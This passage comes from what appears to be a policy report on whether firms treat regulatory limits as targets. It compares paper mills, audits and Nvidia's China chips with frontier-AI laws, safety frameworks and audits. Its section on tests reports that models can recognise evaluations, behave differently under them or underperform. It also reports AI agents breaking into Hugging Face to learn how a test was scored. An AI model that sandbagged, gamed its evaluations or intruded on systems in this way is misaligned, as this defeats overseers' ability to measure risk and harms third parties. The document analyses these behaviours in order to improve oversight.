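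A firm like this is past the minimum in force today, but it may be aiming at the next one. That weakens some of the evidence of over-compliance, because part of the margin may be an early response to a tighter limit. A credible plan to tighten a rule can also lead firms to act years before the change takes effect. The engineers at Grenfell Tower chose insulation well above the energy standard for the same reason, with a bad result for fire safety.

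### Duties without a fixed number

Once a firm meets a regulatory limit, the law allows it to stop there. Some duties are meant to avoid this by requiring firms to produce a plan, make an argument or keep making progress.

Regulators in the pulp mill study used permits to require mills to write their own plans for analysing and reducing particular emissions or hazards. The regulator reviewed each plan, sometimes renegotiated it, and then made it legally binding on that mill. Kagan and colleagues believe this pushed mills to keep up with the best available practice at regular intervals, if not continuously. That seems plausible, because a mill with a good engineer would have to put the engineer's ideas on paper and then carry them out. But the researchers didn't compare mills that had to write plans with mills that didn't. A manager can also write an undemanding plan, so the effect depends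 on whether the reviewer knows enough to reject it.

The safety case that Lord Cullen recommended for oil platforms goes further, because the operator has to argue that its hazards are under control. Writing such an argument is harder than meeting a numerical standard. That difficulty is the duty's appeal, but the building regulator's complaints about applications after the Grenfell Tower fire suggest it is also a weakness.

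Evidence from Australian nursing homes shows that a duty to keep improving can lead to ritual compliance as well as real progress, at least where regulators don't punish a failure to improve.

### The conditions compared

The conditions depend on one another. Honest audits in Gujarat only slightly increased the number of readings within the limit, partly because small breaches seldom led to harsh penalties. Neighbours can't press a firm about a chemical that nobody measures. A precise limit does more harm where a firm can hit it exactly.

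In the table below, evidence for an effect is "strong" if it comes from a randomised trial, a comparison with similar unaffected firms, or several independent studies that agree. It is "weak" if it comes from a single small study or the judgement of people who saw the rule in operation.

| Condition | Effect on going past the minimum | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results vary by chance and regulators punish breaches | Wider margin | Clean American paper mills cut discharges after a neighbour's fine | Strong where regulators do issue fines |
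| The firm can set its result exactly | Firms stop at the line | Leases rewritten after the 1970s rule; heavier Japanese cars; the managers studied by Huo and Sooy | Strong |
| Someone independent measures the result | More honest reports, but little sign of a wider margin | Randomised audits in Gujarat | Strong on honesty, weak on margin |
| The standard is out of date | Firms may fill the gap if they bear the harm themselves | American solvent limits; the survey by Stevens and colleagues | Weak |
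| Firms expect the standard to tighten | They move early | Pulp mills' investments before new rules | Moderate |
| Outsiders can detect the harm and have some power over the firm | Wider margin on what they can detect | Discharges rose when river monitoring fell; interviews by Gunningham and colleagues | Moderate |
| Managers are committed | Wider margin, within what competition allows | Correlations at the mills studied by Kagan and colleagues | Weak to moderate |
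| Colleagues share the manager's fine | Fewer go past the line, and perhaps fewer ignore it | One laboratory experiment by Huo and Sooy | Weak |
| The duty has no fixed number | Some real improvement and some ritual | Continuous improvement in Australian nursing homes | Weak |

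## Frontier AI rules and how developers have responded

The first binding rules on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, took effect only in August 2025, and two American state laws start in 2027. By comparison, economists studying American paper mills had 14 years of discharge reports. We can therefore identify regulatory thresholds that AI developers could aim for much more easily than we can show that they do so. The clearest case of a firm in this industry aiming for a threshold involves a related rule, the American limit on exporting AI chips.

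### Four laws and their lines

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to write a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which AI risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. They must also report serious incidents to the government. Each law uses *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models it covers.

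| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
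| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

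The EU's threshold is the lowest and the least fixed. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", but the Commission can also classify a smaller model this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the line can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. A developer just under the line can't be sure of escaping the duties, unlike a company with an 89.9% lease, which could be sure of its accounting treatment.

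Those duties are broad. Developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter and Meta declined, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the research group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The Code also includes smaller thresholds, such as its recommendation that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, a developer may skip outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones or if the new model is similar to one it already considers safe enough.

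The state laws let developers set the most important standard themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in the framework are then legally binding. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to "take test results into account". If both release such a model, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A developer that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise less.

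New York may be able to limit how far developers treat its minimum standards as targets. Its law requires more detailed frameworks than California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Drafts of the California and New York laws required outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement from both, in New York after fierce opposition.

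Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The audit does not cover whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe, so a pass would show only that the developer had substantially complied.

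The Act addresses some of the incentives that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, and the Act does not provide for back-checks. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. These restrictions protect trade secrets and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but they make it harder to check the auditor's work later.

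Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both audit experience and knowledge of AI safety. This shortage could make auditors bolder, since a firm with more offers than it can accept has less reason to please a client. It could also leave the few qualified auditors dependent on a small number of developers.

### What a developer gains by conforming

On paper, the EU offers developers the strongest advantage for following a standard. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, receives a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. But Christoph wrote in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (February 2026) that the standards in progress were mainly for "high-risk" uses rather than for general-purpose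 models.

Until a suitable standard exists, developers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, though this is weaker than a presumption of compliance. Signing the Code may still mean fewer questions from regulators. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, under which a developer that hasn't signed should explain how its own measures meet the law and may receive more requests for information. The Commission gives the sensible reason that it will know less about how such a developer complies.

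Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it meets a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. No such federal law existed when the Illinois Act passed, since the executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary review of new models. New York's office can also approve federal rules as a substitute, but only for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Neither arrangement protects a developer from a lawsuit over harm, and the Illinois Act leaves rights and remedies under other laws unchanged.

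California came close to offering that protection. A briefing by the law firm Pillsbury described an early version of SB 813 as a "certification shield", because a developer with a certificate from an approved private body could have used it as a defence against certain claims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different text on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law requires a state agency to set up a scheme for designating independent verification organisations by January 2028, but developers don't have to use one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the ordinary rule of American accident law, under which Ford lost the Pinto case.

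The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. This guards directly against claim C, that outsiders take a pass as proof of safety. Politicians' statements may weaken this precaution. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the evaluations would "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial".

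Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, did include a liability shield. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, it would have protected a developer from liability for catastrophes, including mass deaths, if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called publication "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection, and reports that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. If it had passed, publishing those two documents would have become a very attractive compliance target.

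### Nvidia's chips for China (documented)

Some responses by firms are documented in published specifications or policies. Others are suggestive, meaning that they fit the claim but have other plausible explanations. The rest are unknown because the data can't show them.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The limits were based on a chip's link speed (the gigabytes of data it exchanges with other chips each second) and its performance score (trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each). From October 2023 the rule also used density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

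Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, changed its products for China after each rule:

| Chip for China | What Nvidia changed | Licence required at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022), from the A100 | Link speed from 600 to 400; score still 4,992 | Link speed of 600 or more together with a score of 4,800 or more |
| H800 (2023), from the H100 | Link speed from 900 to 400; score still about 15,800 | The same |
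| H20 (after October 2023), related to the H100 | Score from about 15,800 to 2,368; density from 19.4 to 2.9; link speed back to 900 | Score of 4,800 or more; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 |

Nvidia said in 2022 that the A800 met "the U.S. government's clear test for reduced export control". The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached its thresholds for both calculating power and link speed, so Nvidia could cut the link speed and leave the calculating power unchanged. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20's score was 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold.

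Officials closed that gap in October 2023. In December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control it "the very next day". The H20 still went on sale, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's performance score, so the rule did weaken what Nvidia sold. But neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's (4,000 gigabytes a second against about 3,350). Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, and the April 2025 requirement covered it.

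Nvidia's response to the export limit is as clear an example of claim A, that performance clusters at the legal line, as the leases or the Japanese cars. Nvidia fixes a chip's specifications before making it and gains nothing in China by staying further below the limit. Unlike a safety standard, though, an export limit caps what a customer may buy and doesn't make the chip safer, so Nvidia had no neighbours or insurers urging it to stay further below.

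Later limits will be harder to interpret. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, already met both limits. If more chips appear below those limits, some will be there because officials set the limits to include products they had decided to allow.

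### Models just under a compute threshold (unknown)

A developer could probably aim at a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations almost as exactly as Nvidia aimed at the chip-performance threshold of 2,400. According to *Recital 112* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance. A developer can also stop a run early or choose a smaller one.

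The public data can't show whether any developer has deliberately kept a model's training compute just below the 10²⁶-operation threshold. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If those fifteen were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one or two would fall in the top tenth of the range, from about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Even four or more would fall there by chance about 6% of the time.

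The compute estimates are a bigger problem. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders infer it from information such as the number of chips and the length of the run. If such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, and nobody outside the company would know which side of the threshold it was on. A test for bunching needs more precise estimates than that.

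The sources disagree about which developers the state laws cover. CSIS concluded from its count of models with public estimates that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen also list Google and Anthropic among the regulated developers, and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the California law. The CSIS count evidently misses some relevant models.

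A model may also fall below the compute threshold for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI getting better results from a later stage of training. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations also gains little by keeping the next one smaller, because the state laws already treat it as a frontier developer. The threshold matters most to a company approaching it for the first time. That company would probably not turn away customers to stay under the $500 million revenue line, and splitting itself in two wouldn't help, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates.

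Developers can also make a small model capable by training it on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered distilled models, but the final version does not. When Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to do something similar. In Illinois, a state agency must include any changes it recommends to the law in a yearly report from 2029.

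### Safety frameworks under the new laws (suggestive)

If a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it will probably write the framework more carefully and commit to less. Anthropic's response is consistent with more careful writing. In December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law. It kept its older safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary document that could go further than the law or differ from it.

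A company might keep its voluntary commitments separate from its legal compliance document so that prosecutors cannot enforce its more ambitious promises. It might equally want one stable document for regulators and another that its researchers can revise. Either way, the company can weaken the voluntary document while the legal one stays the same.

Nobody seems to have measured whether frameworks in general became vaguer, shorter or longer after January 2026. The versions are mostly public, so a researcher could compare each developer's frameworks before and after that date, with developers outside the law as a control group. Length would be a poor measure, as the nursing homes' care plans suggest, because added qualifications also make a framework longer. A better measure would be the number of promises to take a specific action in response to a specific test result.

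Even a close match between developers' frameworks and the law would be hard to interpret. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. It also cites a 2025 Oxford study finding that companies' existing frameworks aligned substantially with the EU's Code. Developers may therefore be close to the new minimum without having changed their practices. Companies also knew what the laws would contain months in advance, so any drift toward the minimum could have begun before the laws took effect.

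### Voluntary promises (documented change, uncertain cause)

Before these laws, developers relied on promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. CSIS cites a campaign group's tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and other leading developers a C or worse. A 2025 index by another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, found that three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Both groups want stricter regulation and chose their own criteria, but their findings resemble the record of the offshore companies before Macondo, which had good practices on paper and no law requiring them.

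Anthropic then weakened a promise in its 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, replaced much of the policy with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

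The policy's text shows that the promise changed, but the reason is less certain. Anthropic cited competition, and the new wording fits that explanation because it depends on the company's lead over competitors. Legal risk is a less likely motive, because Anthropic had already moved its California compliance into a separate document and the largest fine was $1 million. One revision by one company can't show how often voluntary promises erode. A developer can also decide to pause without having promised to.

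A law like SB 53 would not have kept the promise in place, because it allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code comes closer. Its signatories, including Anthropic, commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. None of the three state laws sets a common level of risk at which every developer must stop, the kind of rule that would answer Anthropic's argument about competitors.

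## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

If a legislature set one limit for all AI developers, whether they treated it as a compliance target would depend on the conditions that mattered for mills, banks and factories. Several of those conditions are different in the AI industry.

| Condition | In other industries | Frontier AI by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Results vary by chance | Paper mills aimed well below their limits | Unknown: scores vary, but developers can practise in private |
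| People can measure the harm | Regulators counted pollution and injuries | Worse, above all for biological weapons |
| Someone independent measures again | False passes fell by about 80% in Gujarat | Worse now, though it could become better |
| Age of the standard | American solvent limits date from around 1970 | Worse: tests can wear out in about two years |
| Number of firms | Often hundreds or thousands | Better for supervision, worse for research |
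| Outside pressure | Mills cleaned up what neighbours could see or smell | Unknown: it pushes both ways |
| Who writes the rule | Usually a regulator, or a firm whose plan a regulator reviews | Worse: developers set their own main standard |

### Chance, harm and a second measurement

Paper mills kept a wide margin partly because they couldn't control each month's discharge exactly. Scores on AI tests also vary by chance. One hacking test simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two runs out of ten, which fits a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Testers reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three runs out of ten and, in a later evaluation, six out of ten. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research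 in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after trivial changes in wording.

Developers might respond as the mills did and aim well below a limit. But a mill has to report its bad months, whereas a developer can usually run a test many times in private before the attempt that counts, so chance can help it pass. Mill operators also knew that some states fined neighbouring mills, but the AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

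Harm is much harder to measure for frontier AI than for water pollution, where regulators can measure milligrams per litre. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found no comparable estimate for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can check forecasts against events. Refinery explosions are rare too, but engineers have a long record of them. Without a measure of harm, a regulator has to limit a substitute, such as a test score. Firms can improve the substitute while the danger grows, as BP did at its Texas City refinery, where injuries fell while leaks rose.

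Repeating a measurement should be easier for AI than for a factory, because a model is a file and an auditor can run the identical version as often as the budget allows. But testing a model well takes skill. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that testers need techniques such as careful prompting, extra tools and further training to bring out what a model can do, and that the developer's own staff know best which of these work. An outside auditor may therefore get a lower score than the developer did even if the developer reported its score honestly, a problem that Gujarat's back-checkers did not have.

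### Old tests, few firms and self-written rules

AI tests become outdated in a way that solvent limits do not. Anterola and colleagues set aside a set of questions about biological threats, and a hacking benchmark on which the best models score about 93%, because models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. If a law required models to score low on one of these tests, every new model would fail, and the regulator would have to raise the limit or drop the test. If a law required a high score on a test that models had nearly maxed out, such as one for refusing dangerous requests, every model would pass and the result would mean little. The American toluene limit still separates a clean workshop from a very dirty one, even if it is set at the wrong level.

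The small number of frontier developers should help a regulator. Schuett and colleagues count a handful and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. If one developer were fined, the others would also hear about it. But having few firms to watch doesn't guarantee close supervision, as the FAA's oversight of Boeing showed.

Outsiders can scrutinize an AI company in some ways that they can't scrutinize a mill. Researchers can test any publicly released model, and a chatbot's users notice its mistakes. But outsiders can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, and ordinary use won't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Competition also pushes developers to move quickly.

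Developers have more control over their main standard than pulp mills had over their pollution plans, because the state AI laws don't require a regulator to approve a framework. Anterola and colleagues compared three developers' thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the company expects, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no such threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

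### When the model can tell that it is a test

Chimneys can't detect when their emissions are being measured, and Volkswagen's cars could detect a test only because engineers had written software to do it. Since 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have reported that frontier models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they detect a test, although nobody designed them to.

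A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, for example by following safety instructions more closely, or it may show less dangerous ability than it has. Either would give a false pass even if the developer and auditor were honest, so a fraud investigation would not find the problem.

It is uncertain how often this affects tests of dangerous ability. Anterola and colleagues mention it as one possible reason Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in trials on biological weapons. The trials were small, so chance is an equally good explanation.

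A model may also interfere with the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. This resembles claim B, that effort goes into passing the check, but here the effort came from the system being tested, not the firm.

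Back-checks like Gujarat's are less useful here, because an auditor who repeats the same test may get the same low score for the same reason. Evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that look just like it, would be closer to the road test that exposed Volkswagen. But almost nobody tries to build a biological weapon in ordinary use, so such evidence shows little about that ability. Testers can also train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain.

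### Rules, principles and auditors

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and make them more specific as good practice emerges. They argue that specific rules give firms certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking and gaming. They would make a few duties specific from the start, mainly those on what developers must report.

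The solvent limits support the worry that rules go out of date, and the leases written to 89.9% support the worry that firms game them. Schuett and colleagues' example of gaming, Volkswagen, fits less well, because a secret program that detects a test would also be fraud under a broad principle.

The weakest part of Schuett and colleagues' case is the assumption that regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The council surveyor at Grenfell Tower could not judge the wall, and the FAA did not understand the software on the 737 MAX. Both were short of staff or information, so these cases don't show that such judgments are impossible, but they do suggest that a broad duty gives little protection until capable reviewers are in place. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that capacity urgently, and they accept that more detailed rules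 might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They also concede that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that this could favour either approach, since a firm that would twist a principle might also game a rule.

Broad duties to achieve an outcome also weaken in practice to "due diligence" once a regulator issues guidance, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). Regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed the guidance will only have to correct its future conduct. At Grenfell, too, designers treated the guidance as if it were the law. Reed and colleagues studied mainly British and EU rules for firms that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, and Microsoft funded the work. Still, the EU's Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show that they meet the AI Act's broad duties, so those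 duties could weaken in the same way.

Reed and colleagues also argue that careful monitoring creates evidence against the firm that does it, so firms have a reason to prefer ignorance. American paper mills could not stay ignorant, because the law required them to measure their discharges. A duty to report AI incidents does less to prevent ignorance, because a developer can report only the incidents it notices.

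Anterola and colleagues want developers to share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, while remaining free to be stricter. Otherwise, a developer with a weak threshold can release models sooner, which puts pressure on the others to match it. Evidence from the pulp industry supports this argument, since competition there limited how far even willing mills could go beyond what the rules required. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause.

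The pulp mill evidence is less informative about developers above the minimum, who would still compete with rivals that only meet it. The industrial evidence is weakest on whether careful firms would lower their standards to match. A discharge limit also forbids discharges above a set level, while crossing the proposed AI threshold would trigger extra safeguards, much as crossing the $10 billion line did for American banks. A developer could stay under an AI threshold by limiting the model's abilities, or by testing it less thoroughly, which would make nobody safer.

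*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to developers' confidential information. It describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. The second level, its near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. It also proposes preventing companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the firms that pay them, and having findings lapse when a model changes enough to undermine them.

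The Gujarat experiment supports nearly all of the proposal as a way to get honest reports. The experiment gives less reason to expect safer products, because honest audits there hardly changed how many readings were within the limit. Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, while an auditor of an AI company may have only the company's own promises. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and they would probably get more work if governments adopted it.

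Levy and Perl go furthest in the opposite direction from Schuett and colleagues. They want an authority to set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical method would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without looking inside the system, and the certificate would be pass or fail. They model this on aviation, where, they report, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the industry's standard. The two 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that record because the MAX's software did what Boeing had specified. The proposed method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, so it would leave out much of the misuse that worries people about frontier models. A numerical limit does let researchers make predictions they can check.

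### A limit on a hacking test

Suppose a law allows a developer to release a model only if it completes the simulated network attack in fewer than 20% of runs. If the official test has ten runs, a model passes with no completions or one. When the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 100 runs |
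|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 38% | 46% |
| 30% | 15% | 1% |

Three mechanisms from other industries predict different behaviour.

*Random discharge.* If the regulator runs the test once and failing has serious consequences, the developer is like a paper mill. To keep the risk of failing at 1%, it has to bring the true rate down to about 1.5%. If the official test has 100 runs, a true rate of about 11% is enough. The developer therefore needs a smaller margin when the test is more accurate, just as mills would if regulators checked annual averages instead of monthly ones.

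If the regulator uses thousands of runs and the developer can practise on the same test, chance hardly affects the score. The developer can train the model to refuse some steps until it scores 19%, just under the limit, and then stop. The developer might leave related abilities that the test doesn't cover as strong as before, much as Nvidia cut the speed of its China chips but not their memory bandwidth.

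The developer can also get a false pass by leaving the model alone and changing the measurement. A model with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of passing a ten-run test, but that rises to about 55% if the developer runs the test five times and submits the best result. The developer could also limit how much text the model can process. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on this test when testers let models process ten times as much text. Or the model might recognise the test and underperform.

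| Explanation | Scores that developers report | Thorough independent retest | If the limit drops from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin against chance | Well below 20%, especially if the test is short | Similar | Reported and retested scores both fall |
| Aiming at the line | Just under 20% | Similar | Both move to just under 10% |
| False pass by the developer | Under 20%, perhaps only just | Higher | Reported scores fall, retested scores don't |
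| Model recognises the test | Low | Also low, unless testers disguise the test | Hard to predict |
| Model can't do the task | Near zero | Similar | No change |

A retest identifies the developer's false passes and needs only one model, so it would work even in an industry with very few firms. It is harder to tell whether a developer is deliberately keeping a model's scores well below the limit or the model can't do the task, because scores are low on every test in both cases. Researchers would have to wait and see whether scores move when the limit changes, or drop after the regulator punishes another developer.

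A single score close to a threshold proves very little. In Anthropic's trials on biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's signal value of 2. The second figure looks suspicious after the leases at 89.9%, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the figures had no margins of error. Anthropic had already treated Opus 4 as over its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution, so a score under 2 didn't exempt the company from its own safeguards.

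### Few developers, few years, no agreed measure of harm

The paper mill study covered 251 mills. There are only five or six leading AI developers, so one company's change of strategy could look like the effect of a law. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all the leading American developers do business in both California and the EU, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many other ways.

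The first binding AI rules are little more than a year old, and people can take years to adjust to a new threshold, so it may be too early to see a response. Paper-making changed slowly enough for economists to separate a fine's effect from the general trend, but AI models improve so fast that the usual rise in test scores could hide a real response to a law.

Even if researchers could show that developers keep well below a limit, they could not yet say how much safer that makes people. Anterola and colleagues try to connect test scores to harm by multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. On their assumptions, keeping the extra cyber harm from a model like Mythos Preview under $1 billion a year would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. They warn that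 this figure depends on inputs they chose. They decline to set a working threshold for biological weapons because they could find no test that covers every stage from idea to attack, that several companies accept, and that is still hard enough to measure today's models.
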